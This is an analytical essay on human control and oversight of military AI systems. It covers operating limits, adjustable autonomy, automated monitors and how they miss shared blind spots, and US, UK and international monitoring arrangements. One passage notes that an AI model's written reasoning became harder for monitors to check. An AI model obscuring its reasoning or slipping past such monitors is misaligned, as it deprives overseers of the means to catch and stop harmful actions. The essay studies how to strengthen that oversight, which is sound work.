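Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, draw on four years of work by a NATO research group. They write that live supervision may be infeasible when communications are blocked, time is too short, there are too many systems to supervise, or the information is too complex for a person to process. In such cases, people may be able to exercise control only beforehand or indirectly.

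*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) recommends making moral decisions as early as possible, because this allows more thought. Early decisions can go out of date, so it also recommends keeping live control for last-minute changes.

One way to carry out an advance decision is to build the operating envelope, the limits people set before launch, into the drone's onboard software. The software checks the drone's position, the time and the drone's actions against these limits. If the drone reaches a limit, the software stops the attack or sends the drone home without waiting for a link or an operator.

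An automatic stop also takes time. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second, and its software needs one second to detect the boundary and three to turn the drone around. The drone travels up to 120 metres in those four seconds. If its position may also be off by 30 metres, the software has to start responding 150 metres before the boundary. With that margin on both sides, a zone 400 metres wide has a usable strip of only 100 metres.

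Automatic limits work best for conditions that the machine can measure reliably. Position and time are fairly easy to measure unless the enemy interferes with satellite navigation. The absence of civilians is much harder to establish, because the software enforcing this limit has to recognise civilians, which it may do badly. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun that fires automatically only in open waters and against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. A person chooses the setting, so the gun doesn't have to detect whether it is in a town.

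Stopping can also be dangerous. A ship whose gun shuts down during a missile attack may sink, and a drone that aborts over a town may endanger people when it lands. An enemy who discovers what triggers a stop can cause one deliberately, for instance by sending false navigation signals that make every drone turn back. The default response therefore has to fit the weapon. An attack drone might hold fire, while a defensive gun might return control to its crew.

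### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that such limits are part of every acceptable autonomous weapon. He adapts the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people reason sensibly about a simplified model of the world. In his version, machines act autonomously only within a simplified model that people give them.

Schraagen's distinction between "mission autonomy" and "platform autonomy" allows a weapon to be autonomous and under human control at once. Mission autonomy covers what the system should do and within which constraints, and it belongs to the people who plan, design, test and authorise its use. Platform autonomy is the weapon's capacity to select and engage targets within those constraints. The Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition that finds and dives into any radar matching criteria that people have set.

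Eggert, who contributed to the same book, objects that people may still need control after a weapon is activated, even if they had control beforehand. Schraagen accepts this but sees no reason to want control over the Harpy after launch, unless one distrusts its criteria or its testing. If a weapon doesn't behave as people intended, he thinks its testers should have discovered this and nobody should use it.

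This reply relies heavily on the tests, and Schraagen himself explains why they may not be enough. In one of his examples, a coalition commander must decide whether to use an AI system from another country. Experts assure him that it has passed thorough tests, but he can't be sure the tests covered his situation. Even perfectly tested criteria can be too broad. If the Harpy strikes a matching radar beside a school, it has followed its instructions, and live control might have been the only way to prevent the attack.

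Bounded autonomy is therefore better at explaining where control lies than at showing that the control is sufficient. It is most convincing when people can state the constraints precisely and the facts behind them are unlikely to change during the mission.

### Autonomy that widens and narrows

Fixed limits on a machine's autonomy can be too strict in good conditions and too loose in bad ones. Under adjustable autonomy, the machine's freedom increases or decreases with the team's performance. A drone team might start with an operator approving each attack. After 300 investigated decisions without an error, headquarters could let the drones attack unless the operator objects. If errors rose past a drift threshold, the operator would have to approve each attack again.

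Investigations are slow, as the six-week average for the cumulative-sum chart showed. They can justify narrowing autonomy next month, but they come too late to save the target of an attack today. Signals such as heavy rain or a jammed link are available at once, so software could use them to narrow autonomy immediately, even though they don't prove that performance has fallen. Widening autonomy should require much stronger evidence, because wrongly widening it usually does more harm than wrongly narrowing it.

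Narrowing autonomy creates more work for people, probably when conditions are already difficult. If bad weather cuts the drones' neglect time from 90 seconds to 30, fan-out falls from four to two. An operator with four drones then has two more than he can supervise. The plan has to specify what those two should do, such as return to base or circle without attacking. Otherwise, he would be responsible for all four without enough time to supervise them.

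Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate a team in which the AI's authority changes as the person and the machine learn from each other. In their hypothetical operation, the team plans a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, which might also cut hospital data links. The simulation calculates how fast the AI's authority changes as

*k*₁*T* + *k*₂*S* − *k*₃*σ*

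where *T* is the person's trust in the AI, *S* is their shared understanding of the situation and *σ* is uncertainty in the environment. The *k* values set how strongly each factor counts. With Maathuis and Cools's starting values, the result is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18. Authority therefore begins to rise despite considerable uncertainty, and uncertainty alone won't reduce it while trust stays high.

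For the first 30 minutes, the simulated person and AI improve and their trust grows. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight mechanism can reduce the AI's autonomy, and the AI's authority drops abruptly. A score that weighs expected military advantage against harm to civilians is positive for only 44% of the simulated window. The plan fails the model's legal test, so the team would have to delay, revise or abandon it.

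Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective because it reproduces the behaviour expected from doctrine. But the simulation involved no soldiers, no working AI and no real attack, and the researchers chose the starting values and the equations. It also assumes that military advantage depends partly on the AI's authority, so reducing that authority automatically lowers the score. The simulation is useful mainly as a warning to designers that a system which waits for trust to fall may narrow autonomy too late.

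### Reserving moral decisions for people

A designer can reserve certain decisions for people instead of adjusting how much the machine does. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe "team design patterns", reusable ways to divide tasks between people and machines. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as life, safety or privacy. Machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made, but may not make their own.

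Their example is a surveillance drone that gets better images by flying low but intrudes on civilians' privacy when it does. The patterns offer several ways to deal with this:

- A person decides before the mission that the drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows the rule.
- The drone works alone until a person sees civilians on the video and takes over.
- The drone's software recognises that civilians are present and asks a person to decide.
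- A person sets a rule beforehand and also makes the final decision at the time.

The patterns make designers specify who decides and when, which the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't do. But they all depend on someone or something recognising the situation. If a person has to notice the civilians, that person may have too little time or may not stay vigilant. If software does it and misses one group of civilians in ten, it won't alert the operator to that group. A rule set in advance has the same weakness, because the drone can't avoid civilians it doesn't detect.

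It is also hard to say whether a machine is carrying out a decision or making one. Van Diggelen and colleagues think a guided torpedo only carries out the decision that people made at launch. They are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound, or an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They leave the boundary to expert judgement, so two experts could apply the same pattern and allow different weapons.

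Eight soldiers worked with a team of robots in virtual reality to find victims after an explosion. Some said human control was important but shouldn't mean approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when they couldn't see what the robots were doing. Van Diggelen and colleagues hadn't yet chosen patterns for the teams, so the trial doesn't show whether any pattern works. They acknowledge that the patterns support human control but don't guarantee it.

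### SYNTHComm's levels and review points

SYNTHComm, the command model from INSS, has five levels of autonomy, each with a prescribed form of human engagement. Its proponents, Elise Annett and James Giordano, want commanders to adjust the level to the mission, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short.

| Level | What the system does | Required human engagement |
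|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Finds patterns and makes recommendations | Interpret and check the outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts results | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks within set parameters | Intervene at set points and hold compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts alone within a defined mission | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
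| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Validate before deployment and set limits in doctrine |

The model also calls for logs that auditors can check and for compulsory human decisions at "defined escalation thresholds". A threshold might be the first attack in a town or a switch from targeting vehicles to targeting buildings. When a machine acts quickly, such checkpoints are better than reviews at fixed intervals. A drone team that can attack every 20 seconds could carry out 45 attacks between reviews if a person checks its work every 15 minutes.

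At levels 4 and 5, most of the required engagement happens before use, so SYNTHComm is close to the position that places human control at that stage. Its advice is hard to follow when a mission is both risky and urgent, because risk is a reason to involve humans more and urgency is a reason to involve them less. Compulsory review can't resolve this conflict if the reviewer has no time to think.

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense a month later, Annett and Giordano argue instead that human approval of a specific strike comes far too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Approving every earlier step would be too slow, so they want to build the commander's intentions into the software.

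One approach represents a machine's behaviour as a spectrum. Slowly changing parts include the mission's aims and legal constraints, while rapidly changing parts include reactions to local events. A weighting function then strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions. For example, it could let a drone dodge obstacles quickly but keep it from leaving its search area to pursue a sudden opportunity.

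The article gives no test results and doesn't explain how to turn a commander's intentions into weights. How quickly a behaviour changes is a poor guide to how much it matters, since a decision to fire may take only a fraction of a second and still kill people. The weights might help keep a machine to its mission, but they don't replace the earlier checkpoints, because a commander may learn something during the attack that isn't in the software.

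### Human control across the life cycle

The NATO research group tried to turn the conditions for meaningful human control into requirements that engineers can implement and test. Boardman and McNeish reproduce the group's examples for each condition. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. The brackets mark a value that each project must fill in.

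The time budget can provide that value. In the earlier example with an alarm, the total time averaged 19 seconds with a standard deviation of 4. The system would have to allow about 26 seconds for the operator to finish in 95% of attacks. Testers could then time trained operators under a realistic workload and reject a design that allowed only 20 seconds. Without such a number, a developer can claim that almost any delay is sufficient.

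Testing each system separately can miss delays that arise when several systems share an operator. Suppose three systems each allow the operator 26 seconds to decide, and he takes 19. Each system passes its own test, but if all three need him at once, he finishes the second decision after 38 seconds and the third after 57, both too late. Boardman and McNeish warn that people may lose control of several connected systems as a whole, even if they appear to control each one.

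Boardman and McNeish also want armed forces to reassess human control during operations, because the enemy, the command structure and the AI can all change. If a faster enemy missile cuts the available time from 30 seconds to 20, meeting last month's requirement is no longer enough. They admit that reassessing control quickly in the field will be challenging and that specific methods still need much work. The life-cycle approach gives designers and commanders a good list of what to check, but it can't give operators more time to intervene than the mission allows.

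### Machines that watch other machines

When people are too slow to step in, another machine may be fast enough. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system takes control and pulls the aircraft up. This can save a pilot who has lost consciousness, which a better display couldn't do.

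Automated monitors can make similar checks on AI systems. Within a fraction of a second, they can compare a drone's position with its permitted zone, check that a target is on the authorised list, or detect a conflict between radar and video data about an object. They can check every drone in a swarm at once, and their performance doesn't decline after a quiet hour. They can stop an action directly, without waiting for an operator to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do.

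The F-16 system's task is easier than a targeting monitor's because the terrain is fixed and mapped, and climbing is nearly always the right response. A targeting monitor has no map of where every civilian is, and it may have to assess the same ambiguous image as the machine it monitors.

Monitors are much less useful if they make the same mistakes as the machine, as the earlier example of two cells sharing one model showed. Suppose a machine makes 500 errors and a monitor catches 90% of them, so 50 get through. If half the errors come from a blind spot that both share, the monitor misses all 250 of those and 25 of the others, so 275 get through. Buying the monitor from a different supplier may not help if both companies trained their models on similar images. A thermal sensor or a simple rule about location is more likely to catch what a video model misses, though a good decoy may fool both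 the thermal sensor and the video model.

False alarms limit monitors too. If the machine makes 10 errors in 10,000 decisions, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of correct decisions produces 9 real alarms and about 200 false ones. Operators who have to confirm each alarm will probably learn to dismiss them. If the monitor stops the machine automatically, it will block about 200 correct actions to prevent 9 errors, which may be acceptable for attacks in a town but dangerous for missile defence.

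Some AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search it for signs of a forbidden plan. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A military overseer should therefore check the machine's actions as well as its reasoning.

However many monitors watch one another, people still have to check the last one, but they can do so without matching its speed. They can feed it simulated violations, such as a drone leaving its zone, and count how many it misses. If it catches 59 in a row, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of violations of that kind. Software can run thousands of these tests overnight, and a monitor doesn't perform better just because it is being tested. But the tests cover only violations that people have thought of, and they need repeating after every update to the monitor or the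 machine it watches.

Somebody also has to decide beforehand what happens if a monitor fails during a mission. The drones could return to base, continue without the monitor or wait for a person to approve each attack. An operator already supervising four drones probably can't take over the monitor's work.

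## Who does the monitoring, and is it being done?

An operator busy with four drones can't also test the software that monitors them, investigate last month's strikes and decide whether to withdraw an update. Somebody else has to do that work. To do it well, they need access to the team's decisions and results, the expertise to interpret them, enough independence to report bad news, and the power to stop the system.

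### Eight possible overseers

Each candidate below falls short on at least one of these requirements. The ratings are rough because countries organise their armed forces differently.

| Overseer | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating unit | Sees every decision | Knows the work, but not the model | Judges itself | Immediate, if its orders allow |
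| Commander | Unit logs and strike results | Operational | Low, because he needs the output | Strong within the command |
| Programme office | Test data, and field logs if units send them | Technical | Low, because it wants the programme to succeed | Can withdraw an update |
| Vendor | The model itself, but often not the classified results | Best on the model | Low, because it sells the product | Can patch or withdraw it, within the contract |
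| Defence-wide AI office | Many programmes, usually on request | Depends on its staff | Moderate | Usually advisory |
| Inspector general | A legal right to most records | Strong on auditing, weaker on AI | Fairly high | Can only recommend |
| Legislature | Hearings, reports and its own auditors | Low without the auditors | High | Money and laws, slowly |
| International body | What states choose to share | Varies | High | None |

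The people who have access to the system and can act quickly mostly want it to keep running. A targeting cell could stop using its software within minutes, but it would have to report its own lapses to a commander who is waiting for targets. Outsiders can report problems more frankly but have a harder time acting on them. Even the Pentagon's inspector general isn't fully independent, since the president can dismiss him and the defense secretary can block an audit on national security grounds, though the secretary must tell Congress.

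Vendors often know the most about the model, but *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, an opinion piece from the British trade body techUK, uses Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to show the danger of depending on them. In February 2026 the US military faced losing a system embedded across its operations, and according to the piece it had no independent way to evaluate how that system behaved. The vendor was the more cautious side in that dispute, so commercial interest doesn't always make a company too optimistic. But an armed force needs its own measurements to tell whether its vendor is too cautious or too confident.

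An armed force could divide the job. The unit would keep the logs and plant test cases, and the programme office would compare units. The commander would have to suspend the system if errors crossed a threshold set in advance, and somebody outside the chain of command would re-investigate a sample of decisions. The sample can be small. If the outsider re-investigates 59 randomly chosen decisions that the unit had called correct and finds no mistakes, he can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such decisions were wrong. Verdiesen found that no independent institution monitors the targeting process during deployment, and this outside check would help fill that gap.

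### The Pentagon's six tenets

The six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2021 call for "real-time monitoring", NPR reported in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The tenets cover governance, troops' trust in the technology, the product's life cycle, checking requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce.

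The tenets are weaker than Directive 3000.09 because they come from a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of them for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, told NPR that the department has signalled that people should implement the memo, but that it isn't a "department instruction". A programme manager who ignores the memo's guidance on monitoring therefore doesn't necessarily break a rule.

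In 2022 the Department of Defense published the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan to put the tenets into practice through 64 efforts. In it, the department gave a Responsible AI Working Council a coordinating role and told the council to formalise that role through a charter. It also told the organisations on the council to name someone responsible for carrying out the plan.

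### The GAO study of October 2026

GAO published its review on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten Pentagon components about one AI project each, selected from more than 300. The selected projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Most respondents had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. According to KJZZ, six had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

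Some of the projects were at an early stage, and an official who is still collecting training data may reasonably answer "don't know" rather than "no" when asked whether monitoring will happen in three years. But an official who doesn't know whether monitoring will happen probably hasn't specified what the software should record.

Ten answers are also too few for a precise estimate across 300 projects. If GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't knows" would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%, or roughly 20 to 200 projects. ExecutiveGov describes the uses as "selected", so even that range may not apply. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that the problem is very rare. If only 5% of officials were in this position, a random group of ten would include three or more of them about 1% of the time.

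The survey can't show how good any monitoring is. A respondent could truthfully say that someone will monitor a project even if the plan is only to check that the server is running. GAO asked officials about their own projects, which gives them a reason to answer favourably. A question about monitoring a project also needn't cover the people who use it, so a programme might track the model's accuracy every day but never measure how many of its errors the analysts catch.

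GAO's findings about the institution are firmer because they are counts rather than samples. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 plan, or 45%, were incomplete in April 2026. This count treats every effort as equally important, and an incomplete effort may be nearly finished. The Responsible AI Division, which supports this work across the department, had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February. If three people divided 300 projects equally, they would have about two working days a year for each project. A full staff of ten would have about seven. The division could at best check how others monitor their systems, since investigating 280 decisions from a single targeting cell would take far longer.

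The working council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work took priority, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four components ran into problems that they thought more collaboration could have eased. When GAO reviewed the council, it still had no charter, four years after the department's plan had called for one. GAO warned that the council could stop meeting again.

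GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended that the department define which organisations are responsible for what in AI. The department agreed, and it has carried out the report's six other recommendations. But in August 2026 officials were still working on the directive that is supposed to define these responsibilities, and they expected to finish it by April 2027, five years after the recommendation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department couldn't fully identify who was in its AI workforce, which makes it difficult to know how many people could do the monitoring.

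The division's place in the Pentagon may also limit its independence. It belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the department moved under the official in charge of research and engineering in August 2025. A 2021 memo put the office in charge of strengthening AI across the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. So the people who promote responsible use work for an office whose main task is to spread AI. This gives the division technical colleagues and early access to projects, but makes it a poor judge of whether the department is adopting AI too fast.

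In two new recommendations, GAO asked the department to give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both, but officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was restructuring. By 22 October the department hadn't carried out either recommendation, and it didn't tell NPR when it would.

Congress could compel the department to act, and GAO asked it to do so on two earlier recommendations. In September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they were worried about agencies putting AI adoption ahead of governance. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *S. 4656* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, proposes rules for the department's secure and accountable use of AI. Even if such a bill passes, Congress will depend on the Pentagon for most of its information about fielded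 systems.

### Hegseth's argument about speed

Defense Secretary Hegseth had already argued against this kind of caution in a speech at SpaceX in January. He called the Pentagon's staffing and committee cycles of months and years unacceptable, and said the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

His argument is strongest against reviews that delay a weapon's delivery to the troops. If a system that finds rocket launchers arrives a year late, the enemy has an extra year to fire them. But most monitoring happens after the system arrives. A unit can start logging decisions and planting test cases on the first day without delaying anything.

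Faster fielding makes monitoring more valuable. If the force stops testing after 30 clean trials instead of 300, the error rate could be as high as nearly 10%, rather than about 1%, and only evidence from the field can narrow that range. Someone who accepts Hegseth's view of the risks should therefore want to move people from testing to monitoring rather than leave seven in ten posts empty.

Monitoring does have drawbacks that Hegseth could point to. Investigators who study past strikes aren't available for other work, and suspending a system during a battle could lead to deaths. These are reasons to choose thresholds carefully and to keep a fallback, such as the previous version of the software. GAO argues that responsible practices speed up adoption. That seems plausible for tools that troops would otherwise distrust, but it's probably less true for tools they already like and use too readily.

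### Britain's directive and its senior officers

Britain has made monitoring compulsory, at least on paper. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, uses "must" for requirements and "should" for good practice. Staff must monitor a system's surroundings to check that it remains inside its operating envelope, and monitor the AI's performance "at an appropriate rate". The rules amount to oversight as well as monitoring because staff must also take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and keep it out of use until people at the right level have reviewed it.

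The directive is less demanding about the people in the team. It counts those who support, train and maintain a system as team members, along with its operators. It also requires each team's overall behaviour to be assured when people and AI train together and learn from each other. But the general duty to monitor in use concerns the AI's performance, so a unit whose analysts had stopped checking its output could still comply. When AI supports risky decisions, the directive says only that a relevant expert *should* also check the output.

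Each main part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement, backed by evidence that auditors could check. When a system passes from developers to users, the new organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. This rule is useful because it is easy to lose track of who is monitoring a system during a handover. Large or risky projects should also have an independent ethics check, but this isn't compulsory.

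In its cover note, the ministry calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that can't yet comply are to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. Readers therefore can't infer from the word "must" that the monitoring is happening.

The first report on the senior officers' work, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), covers 17 organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The ministry says its progress is at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority said they weren't using AI yet. The officers agreed that their biggest problem was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. GAO later found a similar problem in Washington.

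These officers make sure that somebody else has a process, rather than doing the monitoring themselves. The Ministry of Defence describes their role as "strategic and facilitative" and says they aren't responsible for assuring or deploying individual systems. The report commends an arrangement closer to monitoring, in which working-level officers in military units report AI incidents and can refer them up to the senior officer.

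The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. The published evidence can't confirm this because it only summarises what organisations wrote about themselves. The report doesn't include the number of systems monitored, errors found or systems taken out of use. With those numbers, a reader could begin to judge whether JSP 936 works.

Suppliers are another weak point. The officers wanted more consistent contract terms, and some organisations lacked the knowledge to judge what they were buying. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, the duty to monitor performance doesn't yet translate into concrete contract terms. JSP 936 says only that contracts should consider access to data and algorithms after delivery. Without that access, the ministry may have to monitor a model that its vendor won't let it examine. It could still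 measure joint performance from logs of inputs, outputs and operators' responses, provided the contract lets it keep them. The US has a similar problem. GAO lists early testing and continuous evaluation among the difficulties that US agencies, including the Defense Department, face when they buy AI.

Outsiders have also started to examine the directive. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who identified eight areas of difficulty, including evidence management and human–AI interaction. They analysed the directive's requirements, so their paper is better evidence of how hard compliance is than of how many programmes comply. The Defence AI Centre published a handbook for practitioners in 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it reinforces the message that people must manage AI risks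 continuously.

### What other countries publish

Nothing comparable to the GAO study appears to be public for NATO, the Netherlands, Australia, China or Israel.

NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, call for testing and assurance throughout a system's life and for the ability to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been developing a certification standard, which the Ministry of Defence supports. A certificate could help an ally decide whether to trust a system, but it would need an expiry date or regular checks to account for drift.

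Verdiesen's research is still the best public account of who oversees what in the Netherlands. It describes institutions and existing procedures for conventional weapons, so it can't show whether anyone monitors Dutch AI systems in service. Australia's guide extends the legal review of autonomous weapons into their time in service, as Buchan noted, but there seem to be no public figures on how often those later reviews happen. The Australian government's general policy on responsible AI use exempts the defence portfolio.

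The Israeli military says its analysts examine every target independently. It hasn't published how often they reject one, or whether that rate has changed during the war. China has said at the UN that people should keep control of weapons, but it publishes no audits of what its own forces do after a system enters service.

Any of these armed forces might monitor its systems well in secret. The United States and Britain look bad partly because they publish their shortcomings, so it would be unfair to conclude that they do worse than the others.

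### Why harm data matters

All these arrangements concern how the system and its users behave. Somebody also has to find out what happened to the people on the ground, because this is often the only way to learn that a strike was wrong. A unit that relies on video may record a strike as a success, and days later relatives, journalists or a hospital may report that a family was inside the building it hit.

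The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's work on civilian harm in May 2026. Investigating civilian harm matters for AI even when the investigators never look at any software. If they establish that a strike killed civilians, and the log records that analysts had accepted the targeting software's label, the overseers have found an error that both the software and the team missed.

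An armed force that stops collecting harm data can appear to improve. Suppose it carries out 1,000 strikes and 40 hit the wrong target. Its own video reveals 10 of the mistakes, and investigations of civilian harm reveal another 20, so the known error rate is 3%. If the force stops these investigations, the known rate falls to 1%, although 40 strikes still hit the wrong target. Headquarters might mistake the drop for an improvement and give the software more autonomy.

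The loss also affects later versions of the software. Developers who train a new model on strikes recorded as successful would include the 30 undiscovered mistakes as examples of correct targets. If someone finds a fault in the old model a year later, investigators can't find out whom it harmed unless the force has kept the records.

Harm data has its own bias, because people report strikes that killed civilians much more often than strikes that destroyed an empty building by mistake, and they report more from cities with working telephones than from remote areas. Investigators also can't use it to separate the machine's errors from the team's unless somebody links each case to the log. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing proposed that the Pentagon disclose whether AI was involved in each case. That would help, but investigators would also need to know which version of the model the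 unit used and whether the analyst opened the source video.

### International commitments

The best-known international text on this subject is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. Under the declaration, endorsing states should test military AI throughout its life cycle. If a system keeps learning or updating, they should make sure its critical safety features haven't degraded, for instance by monitoring it. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

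The declaration treats users differently from software. It asks states to train users so they are less likely to trust the machine too much, but it doesn't ask anyone to check whether the training still works six months later. The declaration isn't legally binding, and no body verifies that states comply.

About 60 states, not including China, supported the Blueprint for Action agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The blueprint isn't binding, and it mentions continuous monitoring only as one of several measures that its supporters promise to discuss further.

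Some binding rules come close to requiring monitoring. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges parties to review new weapons, though on Buchan's reading they needn't repeat the review until something material changes. The law of war also requires feasible precautions in attack, and a commander who knows that a system's error rate has doubled would arguably break this rule if he carried on as before. But no treaty in force appears to explicitly require anyone to measure the error rate, and a commander who never receives the figure can say he didn't know.

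The European Union's AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after selling them, but it excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The Act will therefore require a company to monitor software it sells in Europe for screening job applicants, but not targeting software it sells to a European army, for which its only duties will come from its contract and national rules.

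States could agree to something similar for military systems, but an international inspector would need to see logs of where a weapon fails, and few armed forces would allow this. They might more readily publish how many AI systems they have in service, how many they monitor, and how many they suspended in the past year. An enemy would learn little about any particular weapon from those totals.
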